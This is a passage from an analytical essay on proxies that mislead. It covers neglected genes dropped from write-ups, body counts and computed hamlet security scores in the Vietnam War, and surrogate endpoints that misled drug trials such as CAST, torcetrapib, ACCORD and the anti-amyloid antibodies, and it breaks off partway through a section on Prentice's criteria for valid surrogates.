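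Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also drop neglected genes when writing up experiments that have already found them. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined experiments that test thousands of genes at once. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a significant change, and as a group they were about as well studied as genes in general. The titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, and those were much better known. Fear of being ignored doesn't seem to justify favoring the familiar ones. Since 2001, papers on less popular genes have tended to receive more citations, though Richardson and colleagues found no such advantage for large-scale experiments.

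The mistake is clearest when researchers neglect a gene despite good evidence and usable methods. Stoeger and colleagues describe one such gene, C1orf106, which has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a disease of the bowel. It had also turned up repeatedly in experiments on gene activity. Nobody followed it up until shortly before their paper, when experiments on the gene itself showed that it helps control the stability of junctions between cells.

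## Body counts and hamlet scores in the Vietnam War

In the summer of 1944, Allied commanders in Normandy could track their progress on a map by the towns they had taken, or by hedgerows when the advance stalled. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a study of how the US Army tried to measure success in Vietnam, begins with Normandy because commanders in Vietnam could not track progress this way. They faced regiments of the North Vietnamese army and also the Viet Cong, southern communist insurgents, many of whom were part-time guerrillas who lived in the contested villages. Taking ground was poor evidence of winning, since the enemy could come back.

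Daddis gives the example of Operation Attleboro in the autumn of 1966. Twenty-one American and South Vietnamese infantry battalions went after a Viet Cong division north-west of Saigon, and aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of bombs in support. The Americans reported 1,016 enemy casualties, and the general in charge was delighted. But after the first week of November the Viet Cong had stopped fighting and withdrawn towards Cambodia. They returned when the Americans left, and their political hold on the local villages was intact.

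Commanders needed something to replace the map, and their strategy suggested what it should be. At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, Robert McNamara and the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, gave General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, a list of goals for the year. One was to wear down enemy forces as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, an economic study of the war, describe the aim as reaching the "crossover point", at which

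enemy deaths + enemy defections > new enemy recruits.

The Americans also had to be able to keep it that way as they withdrew. Westmoreland's intelligence chief bluntly pointed out that anyone who wanted to know how close they were had to count the dead.

The other side of the inequality caused more trouble. In *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, Askonas (2017) argues that the Americans vastly underestimated how many casualties the enemy would accept, and also underestimated how far the enemy controlled its own losses by choosing when not to fight. If the enemy could rest whenever its losses ran too high, as it did during Attleboro, even a perfect count of the dead would not have brought the crossover point closer.

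### Counting the dead

Units reported how many enemy soldiers they had killed, and headquarters added up the reports. According to Daddis, the figures were unreliable because soldiers counted possible kills, counted the same body twice, estimated, exaggerated, and often could not search the terrain properly. Soldiers also had trouble telling dead guerrillas from dead farmers, and had an incentive not to try very hard.

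Officers focused on the body count because they wanted to be promoted. According to Askonas, army officers generally held a field command for six or twelve months, much less time than it takes to build up a district's government. The body count was the one figure an officer could reliably raise during his tour, and he reported it himself. The retired general Douglas Kinnard recalled overhearing a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. According to Kinnard's obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), the general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't," implying that a commander who did not find them could be replaced.

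Major General Julian Ewell was enthusiastic about the body count. In Operation Speedy Express, his division reported 10,899 enemy dead but found only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. A gap this large suggests that many of the dead were unarmed, even though guerrillas do carry off the weapons of their dead. The officials responsible for pacification, the effort to bring villages under government control, were furious because the operation undid years of their work. Westmoreland's successor, Creighton Abrams, gave Ewell a higher command.

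This is an example of Goodhart's law, like the rat tails in Hanoi, but the consequences were worse because one way to raise a body count was to kill civilians. A rat catcher who cheated cost the colonial government a cent. In 1970 the army's general counsel examined whether the emphasis on body counts encouraged soldiers to break the rules on when they could open fire. Dell and Querubin quote the report's conclusion that the accusation had "a certain inescapable logic".

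In 1974 Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and 64 per cent replied. Jones (2026) reports in an article for the US Army War College that 61 per cent of the respondents said body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American killed, a "misleading device to estimate progress". One general called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes another, who wrote that many commanders had sent in false reports to avoid losing their posts.

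The survey is good evidence that senior officers distrusted the figures, although they were looking back on a war that was going badly and more than a third of those asked did not reply. It is weaker evidence of how wrong the figures were, because "often inflated" could mean by a tenth or by a factor of three. Kinnard himself later used stronger wording. According to the obituary, he told *The Washington Post* that 61 per cent had called the count "grossly exaggerated".

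Askonas thinks the totals at headquarters were more accurate than their reputation suggests, probably within 15 or 20 per cent of the truth. The largest share of the reported dead came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more cautious than on infantry patrols. Dell and Querubin consider the body count too unreliable to show how many insurgents died in a given place. Both views could be right. If the civilians whom soldiers counted as guerrillas roughly offset the guerrillas whose bodies nobody found, the national total could be nearly correct even though the figures were useless for judging a single unit or village.

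### More than 180 measures

Westmoreland knew that the body count had limits, and his headquarters collected more than 180 different measures, according to Askonas, who draws on Daddis's work. Its monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports covered force ratios, air sorties, lost weapons, road security and how much of the population the government controlled, among much else. Daddis wrote his study partly to correct the popular story that the Americans lost sight of the war because they counted only corpses.

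The command tracked more than the body count, and Daddis blames its failure on two other problems. Few officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency, least of all in a country they barely understood. The army also never agreed on a strategy, so nobody could say which measures mattered most. The body count made some sense against North Vietnamese regiments in the highlands, but it couldn't show whether a village in the Mekong Delta was freeing itself from the Viet Cong. With no way to rank the measures, Daddis writes, the command was "measuring everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing". Abrams believed population security was a better test than the body count, but he never revised the army's measures to match.

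Many of the figures measured effort. According to Dell and Querubin, the army favoured counts of the days battalions spent on operations and the ammunition they fired, while the air force favoured counts of sorties and tons of bombs. These numbers go up when a military works harder, whether or not the enemy is getting weaker. Officers who took them as progress may have been engaging in surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the thing it is supposed to track. It is hard to be sure, because officers who knew the difference had the same reasons to report high figures.

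The McNamara fallacy in the strict sense, dismissing something because there is no number for it, is less well documented in Vietnam than its name suggests. The usual evidence is a story about Edward Lansdale, an air force general who specialised in counterinsurgency. McNamara was listing factors for measuring the war when Lansdale told him he had left out the "x-factor", the feelings of the Vietnamese people. In the often repeated version, McNamara pencilled it in and then rubbed it out because he couldn't measure it.

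The story is Lansdale's own later recollection. He told a similar one about a briefing in early 1961. *Max Boot's 'Road Not Taken'*, an excerpt from Boot's biography of Lansdale, describes Lansdale dumping a pile of muddy Viet Cong weapons on McNamara's polished desk and saying that the struggle went beyond material things. Lansdale recalled, "I got the feeling that he didn't understand me."

Lansdale was not a neutral witness, though that may well be how it felt. In WGBH's *Conclusion to Lansdale's first service in Vietnam*, an interview recorded long afterwards, he said that officials had shut him out of most discussions of Vietnam in 1961, and he blamed some of the policy mistakes on "letting machines do some thinking for us". His memory was also imperfect. When people quoted his January 1961 memorandum to him, he asked who had written it. The story is a believable portrait of McNamara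 in his early years at the Pentagon, but it can't establish what he thought by the time he was running a large war.

The Americans eventually tried to measure the x-factor. From March 1970, two years after McNamara left office, Vietnamese interviewers carried out a monthly survey of people's attitudes in six randomly chosen hamlets in each province, with fifteen respondents per hamlet.

### What McNamara knew

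William and Philip Taubman's biography *McNamara at War* (2025) makes it even harder to treat McNamara as the model of the fallacy named after him. In an interview with Stanford News, *Examining Robert McNamara’s double life*, Philip Taubman says that McNamara pressed hard for escalation in mid-1965 and decided within months that the war was militarily unwinnable. In April 1966, McNamara told his aide John McNaughton that he wanted to order the troops out "so bad that I can hardly stand it". He also admitted privately that he didn't know of a "single square mile" of Vietnam that had been pacified (quoted from the book in Piesing, 2025, *Did Robert McNamara know Vietnam was unwinnable?*). In public, he kept saying that the war was going well. According to the Publishers Weekly review, *McNamara at War* (2025), he cited misleading statistics to support this claim.

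Much of this rests on McNaughton's private diary, which is better evidence than McNamara's own explanations decades later. This account also fits other records. At a White House meeting in December 1965, President Johnson asked whether it was true that nothing they did militarily would make victory certain. McNamara replied, in words Daddis quotes at the start of his introduction, "That's right. We have been too optimistic."

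Careful measurement seems to have added to McNamara's doubts. *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968* (Basha i Novosejt, 2019) describes an independent study of the air war that McNamara commissioned. The study found, as the CIA had, that bombing had not appreciably reduced North Vietnam's ability to fight in the South, and he took the finding seriously. In June 1966 he nevertheless went along with bombing the North's fuel stores. He told the National Security Council that no senior military leader recommended anything else, but told Johnson in private that the bombing scared him.

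The clearest case of concealment concerned money, which governments count carefully, so the problem was dishonesty rather than poor measurement. McNamara waited until January 1966 to ask Congress for the full cost of the previous year's escalation, which had doubled from earlier projections. He delayed at Johnson's request and against his own judgement. Johnson wanted to protect his domestic programme and avoid a broad tax increase in an election year.

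Why McNamara kept quiet is less certain. Taubman points to his loyalty to Johnson, his belief that a communist victory would spread through the region, and his fear that resigning would encourage North Vietnam. The historian Robert Rakove, reviewing the biography in Alta, adds that public dissent was close to unthinkable for an insider at the time. None of these motives involves faith in numbers. The later years of the war are therefore a weak precedent for the McNamara fallacy, because McNamara had stopped believing the favourable statistics. Better measures would not have helped much when he wouldn't say in public what he had concluded from them.

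McNamara denied having relied too heavily on the body count. In a 1995 *Newsweek* interview, quoted by Watson in *Looking Back on the Vietnam War*, he said this was the wrong question because the real mistake was fighting with conventional tactics instead of winning people over. McNamara had an interest in defending his methods, but Daddis and Askonas, who did not, also put much of the blame on the strategy.

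### How the hamlet scores worked

From 1967 the Americans used the Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated how secure each hamlet was and was meant to measure what the body count missed. At first, American district advisers gave each hamlet a letter from A to E on their own judgement. Two studies in 1968 found that the letters did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the government hired a consulting firm to design something more objective. From July 1969, advisers and their staff worked with South Vietnamese officials to answer 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and the rest quarterly. A computer combined the answers into a score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure).

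Dell and Querubin explain that most of the questions belonged to 19 groups. For each group, the computer first treated a hamlet as equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A to E. It then updated those probabilities with Bayes's rule, using a table of how likely each answer was in each class.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group contained just one question, whether there had been an attack that month. Say the chance of "no attack" was 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.8 in a B, 0.6 in a C, 0.4 in a D and 0.3 in an E. These add up to 3, so after the answer "no attack" the hamlet has a probability of 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.30 of being an A, 0.8 ÷ 3 = 0.27 of being a B, and so on. With 5 points for an A down to 1 for an E, the expected score is

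(5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3) ÷ 3 = 3.53,

which the computer would round to 4. It then combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until one was left. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 made a 4.

The score looked more exact than it was. The probabilities came from a survey of officers in the field. Their estimates varied widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Nobody answered the questions for hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled, which made up about 3 per cent of the monthly observations and were the places the Americans knew least about. Still, large changes in the score did accompany real changes in security.

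### What the bombing did

Air force planners used the scores, along with other information such as enemy movements, to allocate bombing missions in advance. They saw only the score rounded to a whole number, so a hamlet at 4.4999 could appear as a B and one at 4.5001 as an A, though the two were practically the same.

Dell and Querubin used this accident of rounding as something close to an experiment. Military planners tend to bomb places where the insurgency is already growing, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets can't isolate the effect of the bombs. But hamlets just above and just below a threshold had been similar until the score came out. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold, against an average of 28 per cent. During a trial in 1969, when the computer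 produced scores but planners did not receive them, falling below a threshold made no difference to later bombing. This is strong evidence that the lower scores caused the extra strikes.

The study then compared later outcomes on the two sides of the thresholds. The table gives the estimated effect of moving from no bombing to the sample average, which was strikes in about 26 per cent of the remaining months of the American war.

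| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Active Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
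| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

The guerrilla squads matter most because their members came from the village. An increase in squads suggests that more villagers joined the insurgency, not just that fighters moved in from elsewhere. Nearby hamlets showed little sign of benefiting from the bombing either, so it doesn't seem to have frightened their residents into supporting the government.

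The direction of these effects is better established than their size. The study's standard errors imply that the increase in guerrilla squads could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points. Falling below a threshold raised bombing over the rest of the war by only 4.4 points, so an estimate for a 26-point difference in bombing scales up the observed difference about sixfold. The results also apply only to hamlets where the score changed the decision to bomb. Planners with good intelligence about a target would have bombed it anyway, and the study can't show what those strikes achieved. More than 80 per cent of the observations came from around the two upper thresholds, where hamlets were already fairly secure.

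Bombing also affected later scores. A hamlet that fell just below a threshold was more likely to be hit in the next quarter. The strikes made it less secure, the advisers recorded this in their answers, and the computer gave it a lower score, which made further strikes more likely. Two nearly identical hamlets could diverge because rounding had put one of them below the threshold.

This loop doesn't fit any of the four errors very well. Nobody had to fake an answer, and the falling score could be accurate. The planners weren't ignoring security, since they measured it and acted on the result. They wrongly assumed that bombing an insecure hamlet would help, and they took each new low score as a reason to bomb again when it was partly a result of the earlier bombing.

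A second comparison also suggests that strategy mattered more than the choice of measures. In one part of the country the army, which relied on heavy firepower, operated next to the marines, who put more effort into local security and development projects. Hamlets just on the marines' side of the boundary suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there thought better of the Americans and of their own government. Yet the marines also preferred to measure their own effort, such as aid work and cooperation with local forces. Dell and Querubin can't rule out that other differences between the two services played a part.

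### The records that survived

This analysis depends entirely on the wartime obsession with data. The tapes came from two IBM mainframes, one in Saigon and one in Washington, and would probably have been destroyed if a lawsuit involving IBM had not brought them into court. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair, an army base in Washington, and used them to reconstruct the exact scores that the computer had never printed.

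The hamlet data also had flaws. Advisers may have understated Viet Cong activity to show that bombing worked, or overstated it to justify more bombing. The economists therefore checked the data against military records and the attitude surveys, which showed much the same pattern. They also found similar effects in the year after the Americans left, when the South Vietnamese were still collecting the data and American advisers no longer had anything to gain from distorting it. The body count was far less useful to them because, although reported Viet Cong deaths rose with bombing, nobody can tell how many of the dead were Viet Cong.

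An analyst in 1971 could have seen part of this. Even without the rounding thresholds, an ordinary statistical comparison of more and less heavily bombed hamlets gives similar estimates. The comparison wouldn't have settled whether the bombing caused the insurgency or followed it, but it would have been a good reason to find out. Robert Komer, who had directed the pacification programme, wrote in 1970 that full use of the hamlet data might have to be left to academics, who took until 2017 to do it.

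## How biomarkers misled drug trials

Medicine has the best-documented cases of a proxy improving while the target got worse, because medical researchers can run randomized trials. They give a drug to a randomly chosen half of the patients, give the rest a placebo, and measure both the proxy and the target. No comparable experiment can show how the Vietnam War would have gone with better measures.

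The proxy in these cases is a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as blood pressure that a trial measures in place of an outcome such as symptoms or death. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that trials of these outcomes need so many patients and so much time that researchers have a powerful incentive to find a cheaper design. Suppose 4 per cent of patients would otherwise die within a year and a drug prevents a quarter of those deaths. A trial needs about 10,600 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance. If the same drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and patients typically vary by 15, a trial that measures blood pressure needs only about 280 patients and may give an answer within weeks.

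### Why cardiologists suppressed extra heartbeats

In the 1980s more than 400,000 Americans died suddenly of coronary heart disease each year, according to the registry entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Between 8 and 15 per cent of patients who recovered from a heart attack died in the following year. About half of those deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed the cause was an arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

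Many heart attack survivors had extra beats that started in the lower chambers of the heart. They often felt nothing, but a portable recorder could count the beats, and patients with more of them were about four times as likely to die as patients with fewer. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats effectively, so it seemed that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths.

American regulators had approved both drugs only for serious arrhythmias. As DeMets and Friedman recall in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, many doctors nevertheless believed that the drugs should reduce mortality, although earlier trials of such drugs had not shown this. It was reasonable to discount those trials, because most were small, and many had not selected patients with frequent extra beats or may have used the wrong drug or dose. The companies'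 records covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no sign of serious harm, according to Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990).

John Hampton, a cardiologist in Nottingham, described in a 2015 essay for the James Lind Library how one warning went unpublished until 1993. In 1980 his group gave lorcainide, a drug of the same class, to 48 patients who had just had a heart attack, and a placebo to 47. Lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, but nine of the patients who took it died, compared with one on placebo. If the drug had made no difference to deaths, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time. But the group had set out to study arrhythmias, not deaths, and researchers were supposed to treat an unplanned finding as only a hypothesis, so they put the deaths down to chance. Several journals rejected the paper, and the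 company dropped the drug for commercial reasons.

Hampton's group had earlier made the opposite mistake with beta blockers, another class of heart drug. They lost interest in beta blockers after finding that the drugs had little or no effect on arrhythmias following a heart attack, but later trials showed that beta blockers save lives. Because the group judged drugs by their effect on extra heartbeats, it had turned away from beta blockers and towards a drug that probably killed people.

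### What the trial found

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in June 1987. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent on a drug were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. The main trial therefore included only patients whose treatment had already succeeded as measured by the biomarker, the rate of extra beats.

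The investigators planned to test statistically only for a benefit. Before the trial began, its independent monitoring board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a boundary for harm, which it did not expect to need. In September 1988 the board saw the first results, with the groups identified only by code names. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The board judged that 22 deaths were too few to act on and chose not to learn which group was which. By the following April it knew which group was which, and it stopped the encainide and flecainide arms when only about 15 per cent of the expected deaths had been recorded.

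The investigators rushed out a *Preliminary report* (1989) and published final figures in 1991.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, 1989 report | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Patients, 1991 report | 755 | 743 |
| All deaths and cardiac arrests | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
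| Those due to arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |

Over an average of ten months, 56 patients died on the drugs and 25 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 25 patients treated. The figures 63 and 26, which people often quote as deaths, also include seven patients on the drugs and one on placebo whom doctors resuscitated.

Patients on the drugs had no more fainting, angina or non-fatal rhythm problems than patients on placebo, so doctors had little to notice until a patient died. Even then, the death would have looked like a result of the heart disease being treated. This is probably how the companies missed an effect in data on 3,000 patients that a placebo-controlled trial found in 730.

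Moricizine had looked slightly beneficial, so the investigators continued with it alone. This time they also gave some patients a placebo during the first two weeks. In those two weeks, 17 patients died or had a cardiac arrest on moricizine and 3 on placebo. Among patients who went on to long-term treatment, 49 did on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). The first trial had no placebo group to compare with the patients who died while trying out encainide and flecainide, so it may have understated the danger of those drugs.

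The reason the drugs killed patients is still uncertain. The relative risk was 8.7 in patients whose heart attack had left no Q wave (a lasting mark on the electrocardiogram) and 1.7 in those with one. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* presents this difference as a sign that the drugs are more dangerous in heart muscle that is short of blood than in muscle that is already scarred.

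It is also unclear how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. In *Deadly Medicine*, the journalist Thomas Moore compared the toll to that of a war. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) compared drug sales with American coronary deaths from 1982 to 1991. Deaths fell steadily, and the data seemed to rule out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 a year. But the new drugs mostly took sales from older ones of the same broad class. If the older drugs were also harmful, the switch would not show up in national death rates, so the comparison is better evidence against a sudden rise in deaths than against long-running harm.

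The 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the CAST result too broadly, extending it to many heart conditions the trial never studied. If that is right, they repeated an earlier mistake by assuming, without checking, that what was true of one group of patients was true of another.

### How a good marker can give the wrong answer

Thomas Fleming and David DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can fail in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996). The marker may not cause the outcome. For example, damaged heart muscle could cause both extra heartbeats and sudden death, and suppressing the extra beats would not repair the muscle. Or the marker may lie on only one of several paths from disease to death, so that a drug that corrects it does not block the others. A drug can also help through a path that doesn't involve the marker, as beta blockers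 apparently do. Finally, the drug may have effects unrelated to the disease, such as poisoning the patient.

A small example shows how little has to go wrong. Suppose heart patients with many extra beats die at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and those with few at 5 per cent. Grant the cardiologists' assumption that the beats themselves cause the difference. A new drug moves every patient into the second group, which on its own would halve the deaths. But the drug also has a direct toxic effect that adds 7 percentage points:

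change in deaths = change through the marker + direct effect = −5 + 7 = +2 points.

On the drug, 12 per cent of patients die instead of 10. A trial that measured only extra heartbeats would still report success in every patient. If the extra beats were only a sign of damage and suppressing them did no good, 17 per cent would die.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the marker and improving the marker helps patients, yet the treatment harms them. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) states it in terms of average causal effects. If *T* is the treatment, *S* the marker and *Y* the outcome, with higher values better for both, the paradox is that

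effect of *T* on *S* > 0 and effect of *S* on *Y* > 0, but effect of *T* on *Y* < 0.

A drug can improve a biomarker and still raise deaths, even if it isn't toxic. Imagine 100 patients with many extra beats. In 70 of them, suppressing the beats would cut the risk of death from 12 to 4 per cent. In the other 30, whose hearts somehow depend on the extra beats, it would raise the risk from 4 to 10 per cent. Suppressing the beats in everyone would lower expected deaths from 9.6 to 5.8, but a drug that works only in the 30 would raise them to 11.4. The drug would have no side effects, and doctors might check the averages and find that it reduces extra beats and that suppressing extra beats reduces deaths.

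*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed asking before trusting a marker. Might the treatment do direct harm? Might something else explain why the marker and the outcome go together? Might the treatment change the marker in different people from those in whom the marker affects the outcome? These are good questions, but a cardiologist in 1985 could have answered "probably not" to all three in good faith.

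Statisticians have proposed conditions that rule out the paradox since 2007, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) adds another. It also cites work on an individual version of the paradox, in which a drug helps on average but harms some of the people whose markers improve.

### Torcetrapib and the good cholesterol

People with high levels of HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles, so it raises HDL far more than older drugs do. After torcetrapib failed, MDedge quoted a specialist who said its class had been the most promising of all the HDL-raising drugs.

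Pfizer's main trial, which Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) reported in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, enrolled 15,067 patients. All took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, both markers had improved in the torcetrapib group, with HDL up 72 per cent and LDL, the harmful cholesterol, down 25 per cent. But 93 patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 on the statin alone, and major cardiovascular events were 25 per cent more common. Pfizer had planned to run the trial for four and a half years but stopped it in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician.

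Torcetrapib raised blood pressure by about 5 points, which was the obvious possible cause of the drug's harm. However, patients whose blood pressure rose most had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). That comparison isn't randomised, so it doesn't fully rule out blood pressure as a cause. The investigators also suspected aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and the drug's intended effect.

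Later drugs of the same class helped to distinguish between these explanations. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL without torcetrapib's marked effect on blood pressure, but in a trial of about 12,000 patients it made no difference to cardiovascular events (12.9 per cent on the drug against 12.8 per cent on placebo). Anacetrapib reduced coronary events by about 9 per cent, which its investigators could explain by the fall in harmful cholesterol. Torcetrapib therefore probably failed because raising HDL in this way did little or no good and because the drug had a separate toxic effect.

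### Lower blood sugar and more deaths

Among people with type 2 diabetes, those with high blood sugar have more heart attacks and strokes than those whose sugar is better controlled. Doctors track blood sugar with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects the average level over two or three months. In ACCORD, an American and Canadian trial whose main results appeared in 2008, doctors treated 10,251 patients at high cardiovascular risk, aiming for an HbA1c either below 6 per cent, about the normal level, or between 7 and 7.9 per cent.

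Glycated haemoglobin reached 6.4 per cent in the intensive group and 7.5 per cent in the standard group. After an average of three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The death rate was 22 per cent higher under intensive treatment, and the investigators ended that treatment early. The confidence interval for the increase ran from 1 to 46 per cent, so the harm is less certain than in CAST.

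Unlike CAST, which tested particular drugs, ACCORD tested an HbA1c target. Doctors could use any combination of drugs to reach it, and many patients took several at once. Severe low blood sugar, which can be dangerous, was three times as common in the intensive group, but later analyses could not show that it explained the extra deaths. Those deaths occurred mostly among patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7 per cent despite intensive treatment. Within the intensive group, patients with lower HbA1c still had a lower risk of death, so anyone who looked only at that group would have concluded that doctors should try harder to lower it.

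Another large trial, ADVANCE, lowered HbA1c almost as far with gentler treatment and saw no increase in deaths, which suggests that how doctors lowered blood sugar mattered more than the level they reached. HbA1c was still of some use as a marker, since intensive treatment in ACCORD reduced non-fatal heart attacks and slowed damage to the eyes. *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, a 2023 set of slides by DeMets, warns of cases like this, in which a surrogate may correlate with one clinical endpoint but not with others.

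### The dispute over amyloid

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid beta. Experts still disagree about whether this marker has misled anyone. Rare mutations that increase the production of amyloid, or of its stickier forms, cause the disease early in life, and another mutation that reduces production seems to protect people. These mutations are good evidence that amyloid helps cause the disease. But many old people have plaques and no dementia, and a long series of drugs aimed at amyloid failed to help patients.

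Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, in two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, the company reported that the high dose had slowed decline in EMERGE but not in ENGAGE, although plaques shrank a great deal in both. None of the eleven members of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee would accept EMERGE as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021 because it judged that removing amyloid was "reasonably likely" to help patients. Three committee members resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered the drug only for patients in trials, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it was discontinuing the drug for commercial reasons.

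Two later antibodies have clearer results. The table shows how much patients worsened on average over about 18 months, on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning where higher scores are worse.

| Trial | Drug | Placebo | Drug group | Decline on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | Aducanumab, high dose | 1.74 | 1.35 | 22% slower |
| ENGAGE | Aducanumab, high dose | 1.56 | 1.59 | 2% faster |
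| Clarity AD | Lecanemab | 1.66 | 1.21 | 27% slower |
| TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | Donanemab | 2.42 | 1.72 | 29% slower |

Critics look at the differences in points, 0.45 for lecanemab and 0.70 for donanemab. *Disease severity and minimal clinically important differences* (Andrews et al., 2019) estimated that doctors regard a patient's decline as meaningful once it reaches about 1 point in mild impairment or 1.6 in mild dementia. Both differences are below these thresholds. The drugs also have serious risks. Scans showed brain swelling in 13 per cent of patients on lecanemab and 24 per cent on donanemab, compared with about 2 per cent on placebo. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms, but the donanemab investigators attributed three deaths to the treatment. Patients also need regular infusions and repeated scans.

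Defenders reply that a threshold for change in one patient should not be used to judge an average difference between groups, especially early in a disease, when even the placebo groups in these trials worsened by only about 1.6 to 2.4 points in 18 months. They prefer to measure the benefit in time. If decline is steady, patients on lecanemab took 18 months to decline as much as untreated patients did in about 13, a delay of about five months. They expect the delay to grow with longer treatment. The companies have followed patients for several years and report a widening gap, but they compared these patients with untreated people from other studies, who may differ in ways that affect the result.

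Regulators have been similarly divided. The FDA gave full approval to lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, after seeing effects on decline as well as on plaques. European regulators at first refused both drugs, then approved them in 2025 for patients with no more than one copy of a gene variant that raises the risk of swelling and bleeding. In June 2025, the body that advises the National Health Service in England said in draft guidance that the benefits were too small to justify the cost.

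Lecanemab and donanemab removed most of the plaque but left about 70 per cent of the decline. Patients' average scores moved in the same direction as the marker, so neither drug is an example of the surrogate paradox. The problem is judging how much a change in the marker benefits patients. Gantenerumab, another antibody, also removed much of the plaque in two trials that ended in 2022, but its effect on decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Defenders say it worked too slowly and cleared too few patients' brains. Critics think the disease has other causes, which the drugs don't affect or which continue on their own once amyloid has triggered them. Either explanation could be right, and in both cases patients can infer much less from a scan clear of plaque than they might expect.

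## When biomarkers proved to be valid substitutes

Some biomarkers deserve doctors' trust. Drugs that lower blood pressure usually prevent strokes, and drugs that clear HIV from the blood keep people alive. Before anyone had tested them, these markers looked much like the ones that failed. They were easy to measure and correlated with the disease, and doctors could plausibly explain why. Statisticians have therefore looked for tests to distinguish a valid surrogate from a marker that is only correlated with the disease.

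### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a valid surrogate as one for which a test of whether the drug changes the marker is also a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. Call the treatment *Z*, the marker *S* and the true outcome *T*, and write *f*(*T* | *Z*) for the distribution of *T* among patients on a given treatment. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, sets out:

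- The treatment affects the outcome: *f*(*T* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*T*).
- The treatment affects the marker: *f*(*S* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*S*).
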